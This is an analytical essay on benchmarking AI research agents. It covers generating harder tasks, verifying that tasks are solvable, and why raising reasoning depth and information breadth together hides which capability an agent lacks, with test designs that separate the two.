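In the first round, examiners read tasks from an existing benchmark and write new ones of the same kind. Each task has four to six scored parts worth ten points in total. After automatic checks and human review, eight agents each attempt every accepted task three times, with a limit of 20 minutes and 30 steps per run. Several judge models then read each agent's best run on each task and, if it failed, identify the main cause.

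For each category of task, the system summarises where agents got stuck, what worked and which mistakes recurred. The examiners receive this summary before they write the next round. In one category, 14 of the 33 failures happened because the agent relied on an unsupported assumption about how a service worked. A task in the next round therefore required agents to work out a rule by comparing public samples.

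The two rounds took 169 candidate tasks to produce 66 accepted ones. Eight examiners wrote 48 of these in the first round, and three of the eight wrote the other 18 in the second. Guo, Xie and colleagues compare those 18 with the 18 first-round tasks by the same three examiners:

| Average of eight agents | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Score out of 10 | 4.07 | 3.59 |
| Tasks solved at least once in three runs | 23.61% | 19.44% |
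| Tasks solved in all three runs | 10.42% | 6.25% |

The mean score fell by 11.8%, and the rate of three successes in three runs fell by 40%. The 40% fall is a difference of only six combinations of agent and task, from 15 to nine out of 144 (eight agents and 18 tasks). GPT-5.5 improved on this measure, from two tasks to three. Every agent's mean score fell, but these are not eight independent results, because all the agents attempted the same tasks and a few unusually hard ones would lower every score.

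The experiment has no control round in which the same examiners write new tasks without the feedback. Any two sets of 18 tasks will differ somewhat in difficulty, so it is unclear whether the feedback made the second set harder.

The choice of examiners probably made the reported effect of feedback look slightly smaller. Guo, Xie and colleagues picked the three examiners whose first-round tasks had produced the lowest scores. Some of those tasks were probably hard by luck, so a new set written without feedback would likely be a little easier. The choice of examiner also mattered more than the feedback could have. The agents averaged about 5.9 on all 48 first-round tasks and 4.1 on the three selected examiners' tasks, a difference of about 1.8 points, compared with half a point between rounds.

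Filtering also complicates the comparison. In both rounds, the system dropped any task on which one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, earned full marks. This filter made both sets harder than what the examiners wrote, but it doesn't by itself explain a fall in scores from one round to the next. The human reviewers had more discretion. When an examiner produced several valid tasks in a category, the reviewers chose one based partly on trial runs, and a small change in their preferences could have made the second set harder.

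### Requested and measured difficulty

TRACE and EvoProbe only require tasks to be harder than before. A staircase reports its result as a level, so the spacing between levels also matters. If a generator's levels are too close together, the result will be too high. Suppose difficulty rises by one unit per level up to level 3 but by only half a unit per level after that. An agent with an ability of 5 will then settle around level 7 instead of level 5.

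Random errors in task difficulty instead make the agent look less reliable than it is. If tasks at every level are typically two levels too easy or too hard, the agent still succeeds half the time at level 5, its boundary, but its success rate rises more slowly as tasks get easier. It reaches 90% about 3.4 levels below the boundary instead of 2.2.

Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Raising the Bar*, built a system called GETA that requests a specific difficulty and then checks what it got. GETA tests whether language models avoid biased, unethical and toxic answers, so a difficult question is one that few models answer acceptably. Jiang and colleagues first trained a small language model to write questions with a given difficulty and discrimination. In each of ten rounds, GETA does the following for every model under test:

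- It requests questions whose difficulty equals the current estimate of the model's ability.
- The generator writes 100 questions, and all eight models in the study answer them.
- A statistical model based on item response theory estimates the real difficulty and discrimination of each question from those answers.
- The ten questions closest to the request count towards the ability estimate, while those that miss by more than 0.5 help to retrain the generator.

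GETA therefore relies on measured difficulty and treats the requested difficulty as a rough guide. This is sensible because, in a published example with GPT-3.5, the questions are easier than intended. After an ability estimate of 1.51, the next question shown has a difficulty of 1.28, and after an estimate of 1.41, the next has a difficulty of 1.01. Given the discrimination of these questions, the model would pass them about 66% and 75% of the time, not the intended 50%.

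Generating new questions improved GETA's results only a little. Jiang and colleagues compared its scores with public safety leaderboards and with the models' results on other questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, average agreement was 0.875 when GETA used its question generator and 0.859 when it used a fixed set of questions. Replacing the statistical model with a simpler one lowered agreement to 0.488. The models in this study, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old. A current language model might follow a requested difficulty more closely, but an evaluator would still have to measure whether it does.

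If each agent attempt costs $5, a batch of 100 new tasks would cost $4,000 and yield ten that count. Testing the generator in advance is cheaper. The evaluator gives reference agents a sample of tasks from each level, as in Agentick, and replaces the level numbers with the measured difficulties. This works only if new tasks at each level resemble the ones in the sample.

### Checking that a task can be solved

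Measured difficulty doesn't reveal whether a task is impossible, and impossible tasks make up a growing share of the failures as agents solve more of the others. The four systems below rely mainly on different checks:

| System | Check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agentick | A program can play the game | The agent may lack information or memory that the program has |
| EvoProbe | A reference solution earns full marks, and people review the task | The solution may use facts that agents can't discover, and reviewers may miss this |
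| TRACE | Another agent repeats every recorded step | The question may have more than one reasonable answer |
| AgentFrontier | A stronger agent finds the expected answer | The answer may be wrong in a way that both agents share |

Berseth's solving programs for all 37 games have high success rates, so the models' zeros on the five reasoning games probably reflect the models' limits. But some of the programs are not optimal, particularly in games with characters that move at random. A program's success also doesn't guarantee that an agent can succeed in a particular harness. The language models in Agentick saw only the current grid and had no record of earlier turns, which is a serious handicap in a game that requires remembering a sequence.

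A reference solution is weaker evidence that a task can be solved when the examiner writes both the task and the solution. The solution may submit an answer the examiner already knows, which confirms that the grading works but not that anyone could find the answer. Guo, Xie and colleagues therefore don't accept a reference solution as sufficient proof. Their review agents also read failed trial runs alongside the task's code to see whether the tested agent made a mistake or had no way to get the information it needed, and people make the final decision.

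Repeating the steps, as TRACE does, guards against invented facts and dead links, but it can't show that the question leads only to the recorded answer. For example, the question about carrying fish doesn't say how many containers make up "a full set". Repeating the original calculation confirms the arithmetic for one interpretation, but a solver may reasonably choose another. TRACE's validator is meant to catch such ambiguities, but it runs on the same language model as the agent that wrote the question, and Guo, Zhou and colleagues did not have people review every task.

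The most direct way to check that a harder task is still solvable is to have another agent solve it. *Expanding the Capability Frontier of LLM Agents with ZPD-Guided Data Synthesis* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker and a stronger solver. Its system, AgentFrontier, writes questions that combine several related documents, and an agent with search and programming tools makes them more complex over several rounds. The weaker solver, DeepSeek-R1 without tools, then tries each question, and any it solves is too easy. The stronger solver, DeepSeek-V3.1 with tools, gets three attempts at each remaining question. The system keeps the question if at least one attempt succeeds. Questions that fail all three attempts go to human experts, because they could be faulty or exceptionally hard.

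These questions are for training. For an exam, Chen and colleagues use a stricter rule. DeepSeek-R1 must fail a question three times without tools and answer it correctly three times with them. The two rules treat hard questions very differently, as the chances of three independent attempts show:

| Solver's chance of success per attempt | At least one success in three | Three successes in three |
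|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 73% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 49% | 1% |
| 5% | 14% | Under 0.1% |

Under the exam rule, a question that the solver answers correctly half the time has only a one in eight chance of passing this part of the check, although such questions are the most informative for agents of similar ability. The training rule keeps most of these questions, but it sends about half of the questions with a 20% success rate to the experts, along with the faulty ones.

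Choosing questions by what one model can solve also favours similar models. With tools, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 93.1% on the exam, o3 scored 77.6% and GPT-5 scored 75.0%. DeepSeek-V3.1 may have been better at this kind of research, but a closely related model had answered each question correctly three times in a row. The agent that made the questions more complex also ran on DeepSeek-R1, so the same misunderstanding could produce both a wrong answer key and a solution that matches it.

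If an evaluator accepts only tasks that an existing agent can solve, this limits how hard the test can become, and a better agent may pass every task. To make harder tasks, the evaluator needs ones whose answers are easier to check than to find, or ones built backwards from a known solution. If no agent solves a task, someone still has to confirm that it can be solved with the information and tools the agent has.

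## Why joint escalation confuses depth with breadth

If depth and breadth have both risen since an agent's last success, an evaluator can't tell from the failure alone which increase caused it, even when the task is known to be solvable. The agent may have failed to follow the longer chain of reasoning, or it may have followed the chain and missed one of the extra facts. DR-Arena's rules often call for joint escalation, and Agentick's levels also change several settings at once.

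### Two agents with opposite weaknesses

Suppose an agent's chance of success depends on depth and breadth like this:

log-odds of success = 6 − b × depth − c × breadth

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so log-odds of zero mean a 50% chance of success. Each extra step lowers an agent's log-odds by b, and each extra item lowers them by c. Agent X, with b = 1 and c = 0.2, struggles with long chains, while Agent Y, with b = 0.2 and c = 1, struggles with long lists.

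| Depth | Breadth | Agent X succeeds | Agent Y succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 92% | 92% |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 7 | 8% | 8% |
| 8 | 2 | 8% | 92% |
| 2 | 8 | 92% | 8% |

A controller that starts both settings at the same level and always moves them together only gives the agents tasks like those in the first three rows, so it puts both agents' boundary at level 5. But Y is the better choice for a journalist tracing a company's owner through a series of holding firms, and X is the better choice for an analyst filling in a long table of prices.

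More testing on this path can't separate the effects of depth and breadth. When both equal the level L, the formula becomes 6 − (b + c) × L, so even a thousand attempts at each level would give a precise value only for b + c, here 1.2, and not for b or c. An agent with b = c = 0.6 would have the same success curve. Item response theory wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a single ability explains all the results on this path perfectly.

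Results from Lan and colleagues suggest that changing a real agent's harness can help with depth and hurt breadth. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 with and without web tools on questions where the agent must identify a hidden subject and then fill in a table about it. Without tools, the model identified the subject 58% of the time and scored 19.9 out of 100 for individual table entries. With web search through a harness called Smolagents, it identified the subject 63% of the time, but its score for table entries fell to 14.5. Lan and colleagues attribute the weak coverage to Smolagents doing little reasoning before each search, which leads to imprecise queries. With another harness, WebSailor, both results improved. The differences with Smolagents are modest for a test of 220 questions.

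The formula also leaves out tasks that are hard because they are both deep and broad. Lan and colleagues found that in about a quarter of cases, the agent's searches produced more text than it could handle. Suppose agent Z has b = c = 0.35, and its formula also subtracts 0.1 × depth × breadth. It too succeeds half the time at level 5, but it succeeds 71% of the time at depth 8 and breadth 2, or at depth 2 and breadth 8. Neither depth nor breadth is a serious problem for Z until the other rises as well. An evaluator whose users only ask questions that are equally deep and broad may not need to know which kind of agent this is, but anyone who wants to fix the agent or use it for other tasks will.

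### How breadth lowers success without a harder step

An agent that gets each fact right 95% of the time, independently, has a 73.5% chance of getting six facts right. It has the same chance of completing six dependent steps at 95% each. If the evaluator requires a perfect answer, both kinds of failure get the same score, although one wrong fact doesn't affect the other five and an early mistake in a chain usually ruins the rest. With 14 facts, the chance of a perfect answer falls to 49%, so the agent has passed its capability boundary for breadth, even though every fact is as easy as the first and it still gets 95% of them right on average.

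People also make mistakes on long lists of easy facts. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang et al., 2025) asked agents to fill in large tables, one of which lists all 533 concerts on Taylor Swift's tours between 2010 and May 2025. The best agent system completed 5.1% of the tables without error. Individual people managed only 20%, but groups who checked one another's work came close to 100%, so no single entry was too hard for people. The agents could also find most of the individual facts, and their score for table entries approached 80 out of 100 with enough retries.

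Newer agents show the same pattern. Jeong (2026), in *Ko-WideSearch*, tested 20 models on 228 tables about Korean subjects such as elections, dynasties and sports seasons. These are the results for GPT-5.5, the model with the most complete rows:

| What the score measures | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Finding the right set of rows | 92.8 |
| Filling in the cells of those rows | 74.3 |
| Getting every cell in a row right | 53.7 |
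| Getting the whole table right | 19.3% of tables |

The first three rows are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missing and invented entries.

These results fit the idea that errors compound, but not the assumption that they are independent. The tables have an average of 64 cells to fill in. Even if GPT-5.5 got each cell right 95% of the time, independent errors would leave only about 4% of 64-cell tables perfect. Its errors must therefore cluster, with many in some tables and none in others. This could happen if the agent fills a whole column from one unreliable source. A calculation that assumes independence can greatly exaggerate how fast success falls with breadth, so an evaluator can't use it to subtract the effect of breadth from a joint result.

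Jeong also found that larger sets were not harder. The average score for complete rows was 35.4 for tables with 8 to 15 rows, 31.2 for 16 to 30 rows, and 35.0 for more than 30. But this score is calculated row by row, so it would stay flat even if each extra row gave the agent another chance to make a mistake. It shows that individual rows don't get harder as the table grows, but it doesn't measure whether the agent can complete the whole table.

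An evaluator who adds a column to increase breadth may also increase depth without noticing. In one of the hardest tasks, the agent has to list the winners of two rounds of Korean provincial elections. Their parties are on the results page, but their ages are in separate biographies, so asking for ages adds both another fact and another search step per winner. GPT-5.5 scored 75.1 for complete rows when everything was on one page and 50.8 when the agent had to consult other pages. As Jeong notes, the single-page tables all come from the easiest level, so part of that gap reflects other differences.

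### How a wrong target hides breadth

If an agent chooses the wrong target in a DR-Arena question, its answer gives almost no evidence about how well it handles breadth. Suppose the question describes the Game Boy and asks for its battery life, launch price and processor. An agent that mistakes it for the Atari Lynx may report all three facts about the Lynx correctly, but none of them will match the rubric, so the evaluator can't tell how good the agent is at collecting facts.

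This can make a weaker agent appear to have less trouble with breadth. Take two agents that both supply all the requested facts half the time once they have the right target:

| Chance of finding the target | Wrong target | Right target, missing facts | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| 30% | 70% | 15% | 15% |

The agents are equally good at collecting facts, but the stronger one has three times as many recorded breadth failures because it reaches the fact-collecting stage three times as often. A single agent likewise has fewer recorded breadth failures as depth rises, because it finds fewer targets and so has fewer opportunities to miss a fact.

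Jeong, for example, classifies ten models' failures on each table by the first stage at which the model failed. Claude Opus 4.7 found essentially the right rows but got at least one cell wrong in 66% of tables. GPT-5.4-nano, a much smaller model, failed at that stage in only about 40%, judging from its other results. Yet it was far worse at filling in cells, scoring 26.6 in the rows it found, compared with 75.6 for Claude Opus 4.7. It had fewer failures at the cell stage because it so often failed earlier, by getting the set of rows wrong.

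Masking may also explain much of a large gap in the results of Lan and colleagues. They built some of their questions by taking a difficult search question and adding a table about its answer, and the rest by taking an existing table task and replacing the name of its subject with a description.

| How the question began | Subject identified | Score for table entries |
|---|---|---|
| As a difficult search question | 33.3% | 9.0 |
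| As a table task | 88.8% | 34.8 |

The scores for table entries differ by a factor of almost four between the two groups. If answers about the wrong subject earned nothing, the average score when the agent found the right subject would be about 27 for the first group and 39 for the second, so most of the gap would come from finding the subject. This estimate is rough because the groups differ in other ways. Greater breadth is unlikely to explain the first group's low scores, because its tables are smaller, with about 248 pieces of information on average compared with 519 in the second group.

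### The published console match

A related problem appears in the match that Gao and colleagues publish in full, between Perplexity's Sonar Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 on the topic of handheld game consoles. The controller calls for a joint increase, but only one setting rises.

| Round | Depth if every planned increase had happened | Recorded depth | Recorded breadth | Consoles the answer must cover | Winner |
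|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Sonar Pro, 1 point |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Claude, 1 point |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | Sonar Pro, 1 point |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | Claude, 2 points |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 | Claude, 2 points |

The opening question asks for two 1990s handhelds that could play the same games as their makers' home consoles, along with their prices, battery counts and battery life. Both agents answer correctly, and Sonar Pro wins on formatting. The match record gives the next move as "Depth+1 & Width+1", but the next question has a breadth of 3 and a depth of 2.

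The algorithm can raise breadth without raising depth. Depth stays the same when the current page has no child page to move to, but breadth is a counter that goes up whenever the rules require it, even if the crawler can't find enough sibling pages. An evaluator who read only the planned moves would conclude that both settings had risen.

In round 2, the agents have to identify the Game Boy from a description and compare its batteries with those of the Atari Lynx and Sega Game Gear. Both find the Game Boy. Sonar Pro estimates its battery life at 10 to 15 hours and Claude at 15 to 35 hours. The examiner considers Claude's estimate more accurate and tags Sonar Pro's answer as a breadth failure, so only breadth rises.

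In round 3, Claude must give the price, processor type and battery count of three colour handhelds sold between 1989 and 1991. The recorded depth is still 2, but the question as printed has no hidden target to work out. Claude names the right consoles but wrongly describes the Lynx's processor as 16-bit, and loses. A wrong number in round 2 was a breadth failure, so a wrong processor should presumably be one too. But the controller again selects a joint increase, and depth again stays at 2. The rules reserve joint increases for losers that failed on both depth and breadth, or only on presentation.

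In round 4, breadth reaches 5, its highest level so far, but the printed question is one of the smallest tasks and is narrower than the previous one. It asks only for the Game Boy's two primary competitors, one from 1989 and one from 1991. The original question may have asked for more. The paper probably shortens the questions, since the examiner's verdict in round 2 quotes a phrase that isn't in the printed version of that round's question.

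Both agents name the Atari Lynx as the 1989 competitor. For 1991, Claude names the Game Gear and Sonar Pro names the NEC TurboExpress. The examiner decides that the TurboExpress was too niche to count, and tags Sonar Pro's answer as a breadth failure. In round 5, which asks for the same competitors and some further details, Sonar Pro makes the same choice, but the examiner calls it "a critical logic failure", its term for a problem with depth.

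The mistake could reasonably be described either way, because the 1991 competitor is one of the items the agent has to collect and also one it has to identify from a description. The choice determines the next task. If the examiner had treated the mistake as a depth failure in round 4, the controller would have tried to raise depth and left breadth at 5.

The number of items or steps probably did not cause Sonar Pro's failure either. It had correctly included the Game Gear in its answer to round 3, so it could find the console. It disagreed with the examiner about which of two consoles was the "main" competitor, and that one disagreement accounts for four of Claude's five points. The match ended with breadth at 6, but this is weak evidence of how many facts either agent could collect.

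### What the failure tags can separate

The tags are DR-Arena's answer to the problem of agents X and Y. On a joint path, X should collect mostly depth tags and Y mostly breadth tags, even though their success rates are the same. Gao and colleagues call the two capabilities "orthogonal", meaning independent of each other, and argue that the tags disentangle failures of reasoning from failures to gather information. They report these shares of each agent's failures:

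| Agent | Depth | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-5.1 | 27% | 26% |

Another 20% to 30% of each agent's failures are tagged "both". Gao and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.1 is balanced and that o3 reasons well but covers too little. Sonar Pro and Grok 4 show the opposite tendency, with depth shares of 37% and 30%.

A correctly assigned breadth tag is evidence that the agent succeeded at that depth and failed at that breadth. A depth tag isn't evidence of success at that breadth, because an agent with the wrong target hasn't shown how well it collects facts. The line between "depth" and "both" is especially unclear. Almost any depth failure could also count as "both", because an agent that describes the wrong console will nearly always lack the requested facts about the right one. The published grading instructions explain the depth and breadth tags but don't say when to use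 "both".

Masking could also explain o3's profile. If o3 finds the right target more often than other agents, it has more chances to miss facts, and its breadth share will be higher even if it collects facts equally well. The shares are percentages of failures, so reducing one kind of failure increases the share of the others. o3's results are good evidence that choosing the wrong target was a relatively small part of its problem, but weaker evidence that its coverage was poor.

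The controller also influenced the shares, because it chose the later tasks in response to the tags. Suppose an agent gets each step and each fact right 90% of the time, so that it has no particular weakness:

| Question | Wrong target | Right target, missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Opening question, depth 2 and breadth 2 | 19% | 15% |
| After a breadth tag, depth 2 and breadth 3 | 19% | 22% |
| After a depth tag, depth 3 and breadth 2 | 27% | 14% |

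After one breadth or depth failure, which may be pure chance, the agent becomes more likely to have another of the same kind. The tags then make a balanced agent look specialised. This effect was probably moderate in the tournament, because nearly half of the 789 questions opened a match and the controller had no influence on those. Shares for the opening questions alone would avoid the effect, but Gao and colleagues don't report them.

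The shares also depend on the opponents. Winners get no tags, so an omission counts against an agent only when its opponent does better, and the agents didn't all face the same opponents.

The samples are also fairly small, averaging about 263 questions per agent. GPT-5.1, which had the lowest failure rate, failed to win half of its questions. If o3 had around 140 failures, the 11-point gap between its depth and breadth shares would have a standard error of about six points. The gap may well be real, but it is too uncertain to support a detailed profile of the agent.

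Across all agents, 32.3% of losses had a depth tag and 30.0% had a breadth tag. Gao and colleagues say this balance confirms that the test puts equal pressure on both capabilities. But a test that puts more pressure on one capability can also produce similar numbers of failures. Matches most often ended at depth 2, while many reached a breadth of 4 to 7. The balance could also hide large differences between agents, since an even mix of agents like X and agents like Y would produce it too.

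### Whether the difficulty changed as planned

Checks on the examiner's judgment don't show whether the tags are right. Gao and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 regrade 50 of the matches, and their verdicts agreed with the original ones 93% and 89% of the time, respectively. This comparison covers who won and by how much, but not why the loser lost. Two examiners can agree that Sonar Pro lost round 4 and still disagree about the tag.

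The human audit came closer to addressing this issue. Its survey asked annotators to compare each question with the previous one and say whether the difficulty or scope had "actually" changed as planned, for example by one level of depth. The console match calls for this check, but the published results table has no row for it.

The nearest row reports that 96.9% of the controller's moves were correct, but the annotators judged whether the controller was right to choose to go deeper or broader, not whether the next question did so. The figure corresponds to 62 of 64 questions, although only 34 of those questions followed an earlier one in the same match. The first move in the console match would pass this check because the rules call for a joint increase after a loss on formatting. It would fail the unreported check of whether the next question carried out the move, because depth never rose.

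## Test designs that separate depth from breadth

### Raising one setting at a time

Agents X and Y have the same success rate at every level of joint escalation, but their results differ as soon as the evaluator raises one setting and keeps the other at its minimum:

| Depth | Breadth | Agent X succeeds | Agent Y succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 69% | 98% |
| 1 | 5 | 98% | 69% |

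Forty tasks at each of the last two settings are enough to show this. The gap between 69% and 98% has a standard error of about eight percentage points, and the 80 attempts cost $400 at $5 each. Running two staircases, one for depth and one for breadth, is even cheaper. With breadth held at 1, X's boundary is at a depth of 5.8 and Y's is at 25. A depth of 25 is probably more than the task source can supply, in which case the evaluator could report only that Y passed the hardest tasks available.

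Developers often use separate benchmarks to test depth and breadth. *Web2BigTable* (2026), which presents a system for collecting information from the web, reports results on WideSearch for breadth and on XBench-DeepSearch for depth. But these benchmarks also differ in subject matter and scoring, so a higher score on one doesn't mean the system is better at that kind of task.

Single-setting tests also miss what happens when both settings are high. Agent Z, which struggles only with the combination, passes 97% of tasks at depth 5 and breadth 1, and 97% at depth 1 and breadth 5. An evaluator who assumed that the two effects add up would predict 83% success at depth 5 and breadth 5, but Z's actual rate there is 50%.

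### Testing a grid

To measure the combined effect of depth and breadth, the evaluator can test several depths at several breadths. The results give four numbers for each agent: its starting performance, the drop in performance with each extra step, the drop with each extra item, and an interaction, which is the additional drop when both depth and breadth are high.

A grid with depths and breadths of 2, 4, 6 and 8 has 16 cells. For agent Z, whose true interaction is 0.1, the precision is roughly:

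| Attempts per cell | Total attempts | Cost at $5 each | Standard error of a 50% success rate in one cell | Standard error of the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 160 | $800 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 640 | $3,200 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

With ten attempts, a measured success rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 80%. The interaction is easier to estimate because the estimate uses data from all the cells, but with 160 attempts the evaluator would still usually fail to distinguish Z's interaction from zero. With 640, the evaluator would usually detect it. Z passes nearly every task in the easiest corner of the grid and almost none in the hardest, so those cells add little information. A short pilot can show which cells to give more attempts.

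Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCE-Bench*, tested 13 models on a larger grid, using planning tasks instead of web research. In one of the six kinds of task, the agent fills the empty slots in a course timetable. Each slot has 25 candidate courses, only one of which is right. Some wrong candidates break a rule for that slot, such as a price limit. Others, called decoys, fit the slot but break a rule for the whole timetable, such as a limit on the total price. The grid varies the number of empty slots, from 1 to 21, and the number of decoys, from 0 to 25.

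Yang and colleagues first varied one setting at a time. With no decoys, agents took more steps as the number of empty slots rose, which confirms that the tasks got longer but doesn't show whether they got harder. With 15 empty slots, scores fell as the number of decoys rose. Average success across the full grid of 54 cells ranged from 0.6% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 84.9% for the largest. Each cell contains only six tasks, one of each kind, so its success rate can have a standard error of up to 20 percentage points. The results are therefore precise enough to show scores falling across the grid, but not to pinpoint a model's boundary.

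The number of empty slots and the number of decoys are not fully independent, although Yang and colleagues call them orthogonal. The design divides the decoys among the slots, so 15 decoys all compete for the same choice if there is one empty slot, but average one per choice if there are 15. Adding slots also increases more than breadth. Some rules apply to the whole timetable, so each choice restricts the others, and adding slots lengthens the series of dependent decisions.

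Adding a third setting to a grid greatly increases the number of attempts needed. *Search-RSI* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions into 27 cells, with three levels each for the number of steps (hop depth), the rarity of the relation between two facts, and the number of similar-looking wrong answers (distractor density). At 40 attempts per cell, this grid would require 1,080 attempts. Search-RSI trains agents to answer questions about images by searching, which produces many attempts anyway. It uses the results to find cells where the agent sometimes succeeds, then creates more questions there.

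### Supplying the target

The evaluator can name the target in the question so that misidentifying it doesn't hide how well an agent collects facts. For example, the question can ask about "the Game Boy" instead of "the 1989 handheld from the creator of Game & Watch". A separate question can test whether the agent identifies the console from its description.

Suppose an agent identifies the target 60% of the time and, when given the target, answers perfectly 50% of the time. If the two parts don't affect each other, the agent should answer 30% of the full questions perfectly. If it answers only 20% perfectly, finding the target has made the rest of the task harder, perhaps because the pages it read filled much of its context window. Detecting a ten-point gap reliably takes more than 200 attempts at each of the three versions. With 40 attempts at each, the gap has a standard error of about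 nine points.

WideSearch and DeepWideSearch, both published in 2025, contain many questions that could form such pairs. WideSearch gives the agent a question and column headings for a table, and the agent has to find every row and fill in the cells. Wong and colleagues report that people took 2.3 hours per table on average and consulted 44 web pages. Finding the main subject is easy, taking an average of 1.24 search steps according to Lan and colleagues. DeepWideSearch reuses 135 of these questions but hides the subject's name, which raises the average to 4.55 steps. The original version of each question asks for the same table but names the subject.

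Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WebSwarm*, ran GLM-4.5 on the English questions from both benchmarks in two harnesses. One uses a single agent, and the other, WebSwarm, lets an agent delegate parts of the task to other agents, which can delegate in turn.

| Harness | Benchmark | Score for cells | Score for complete rows | Perfect tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | WideSearch | 64.6 | 33.2 | 4.0% |
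| Single agent | DeepWideSearch | 46.6 | 20.1 | 4.0% |
| WebSwarm | WideSearch | 74.4 | 44.1 | 7.0% |
| WebSwarm | DeepWideSearch | 58.4 | 29.6 | 6.6% |

Cell scores are 16 to 18 points lower on DeepWideSearch than on WideSearch, while the share of perfect tables barely changes. There are too few perfect tables to show the difference. For WebSwarm, 7% is seven tables out of 100, and 6.6% is consistent with five out of 76. The cell scores don't cleanly measure how much hiding the subject lowers scores either, because DeepWideSearch also includes questions with no counterpart in WideSearch. Comparing scores on the original and rewritten versions of the same questions would give a better estimate.

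The evaluator can also supply the complete list of rows and ask only for the missing cells. This separates finding all the members of a set from looking up facts about them, two skills that a single breadth score combines.

### Grading every step and every item

Grading intermediate results requires no extra attempts, but the evaluator needs an answer key for each step. Lv and colleagues record how often an agent finds each fact in a chain. These records can distinguish two agents that both reach the final answer half the time:

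| Step | Attempts in which agent P gets this far | P's success on this step alone | Attempts in which agent Q gets this far | Q's success on this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 90% | 95% | 63% | 79% |
| 3 | 50% | 56% | 50% | 79% |

In this constructed example, P has trouble with something in the third step, while Q loses about a fifth of its remaining attempts at every step. A longer chain would predictably lower Q's success rate, but P might do well on one that left out whatever caused the trouble. Each step's success rate counts only the attempts that reached that step, so early failures don't hide later ones.

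An agent can miss a step because the evidence it needs is unavailable. In a pilot by Lv and colleagues, 29% of newly generated questions depended on evidence that was missing from the searchable collection. These questions came to account for 41% of all negative rewards in training, so the agent was often penalised for failing to find evidence that wasn't there. Search-RSI now adds the evidence to the collection together with the question. An evaluator who grades individual steps should at least check that the evidence for each one is available.

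Finding the evidence and using it correctly are also different skills. *CORE* (2026), which presents a search system for research agents, reports both the share of relevant evidence an agent finds and the share of questions it answers correctly. In one test, the agent found 35.6% of the evidence and answered 28.5% of the questions correctly, which suggests its main problem was finding the evidence. In another, the figures were 94.5% and 94.9%. Accuracy can exceed the share of evidence found because an agent may not need every document or may already know part of the answer.

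For tables, Lan and colleagues use the identification of the subject and the rows as measures of depth, and the contents of the table as measures of breadth. Their most successful system, Claude Sonnet 4 in the WebSailor harness, had these average results:

| What the grader checks | Result |
|---|---|
| Main subject | 70.9% correct |
| Set of rows | 42.0 |
| Individual cells | 32.9 |
| Complete rows | 16.9 |
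| Whole table | 2.4% correct |

If answers about the wrong subject earned nothing, the system would have scored about 46 on individual cells when it found the right subject, so it had trouble with the table even then. The two kinds of score also differ by topic. Finance was among the best topics for identifying subjects and rows, but its average score for complete rows was only 8.

"Item-F1" measures individual cells in DeepWideSearch but the set of rows in Jeong's Korean benchmark, while "Column-F1" does the reverse. GPT-5.5's Item-F1 of 92.8 on the Korean tables is therefore not comparable with WebSwarm's 58.4 on DeepWideSearch.

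In breadth tests, grading each cell distinguishes missing facts from wrong ones. Wong and colleagues found that omissions were the larger problem. *SearchOS-V1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses omissions with a system that keeps a shared record of unfilled cells and uses it to assign further searches. On WideSearch, the system found 79.7% of the required cells, compared with 74.2% for the best of the other systems tested. 83.9% of its entries were correct, almost the same as the best alternative's 83.8%.

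SearchOS-V1 scored 80.3 overall for cells and 56.5 for complete rows. Both are higher than WebSwarm's scores on WideSearch, but Zhang and colleagues used a newer model and counted the best of three runs for each question. In Wong and colleagues' tests of a multi-agent system built on Claude Sonnet 4, counting the best of four runs instead of the average raised the score for cells from 62.2 to 73.1.

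### Models with several abilities

The item response models described earlier give each agent a single ability score. Multidimensional models can give separate scores for depth and breadth, and estimate how much each task depends on each ability.

In a compensatory model, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other:

log-odds of success = a₁ × depth ability + a₂ × breadth ability − difficulty

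Here a₁ and a₂ are the task's discriminations for the two abilities. In a non-compensatory model, the agent has to succeed at both parts, so the model multiplies the two probabilities. The choice matters most for unbalanced agents. This table uses discriminations of 1 and splits the difficulty of the task between its two parts:

| Depth ability minus depth difficulty | Breadth ability minus breadth difficulty | Compensatory | Non-compensatory |
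|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 53% |
| 3 | −1 | 88% | 26% |

The non-compensatory form suits DR-Arena's questions better, because an agent that describes the wrong console can't make up for it by collecting more facts.

These models need much more data. With 30 tasks and ten reference agents, the compensatory model has about 110 numbers to estimate (three for each task and two for each agent), compared with about 40 for the Rasch model. Repeating each task makes the success rates more precise but doesn't add to the 300 combinations of agent and task. Educational testers usually fit multidimensional models to the results of hundreds or thousands of people.

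The reference agents also need different relative strengths. If the agents that are better at long chains are always better at long lists, the results can't show that depth and breadth are separate abilities. Some tasks should depend on only one ability, so that the evaluator can tell which estimated ability is depth and which is breadth. The grid is therefore more practical for most agent evaluations. It treats each task's depth and breadth as known and needs only four numbers per agent.

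Dividing questions into types doesn't by itself show that agents have a separate ability for each type. *From Intent to Evidence* (Liu, Tan et al., 2026) defines four skills for research agents using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the mappings between them. The skills are following a chain of evidence, checking claims across several sources, putting fragmented information in order, and rejecting false assumptions. The paper's benchmark has 296 questions, and the best of 16 systems averaged 19.9%.

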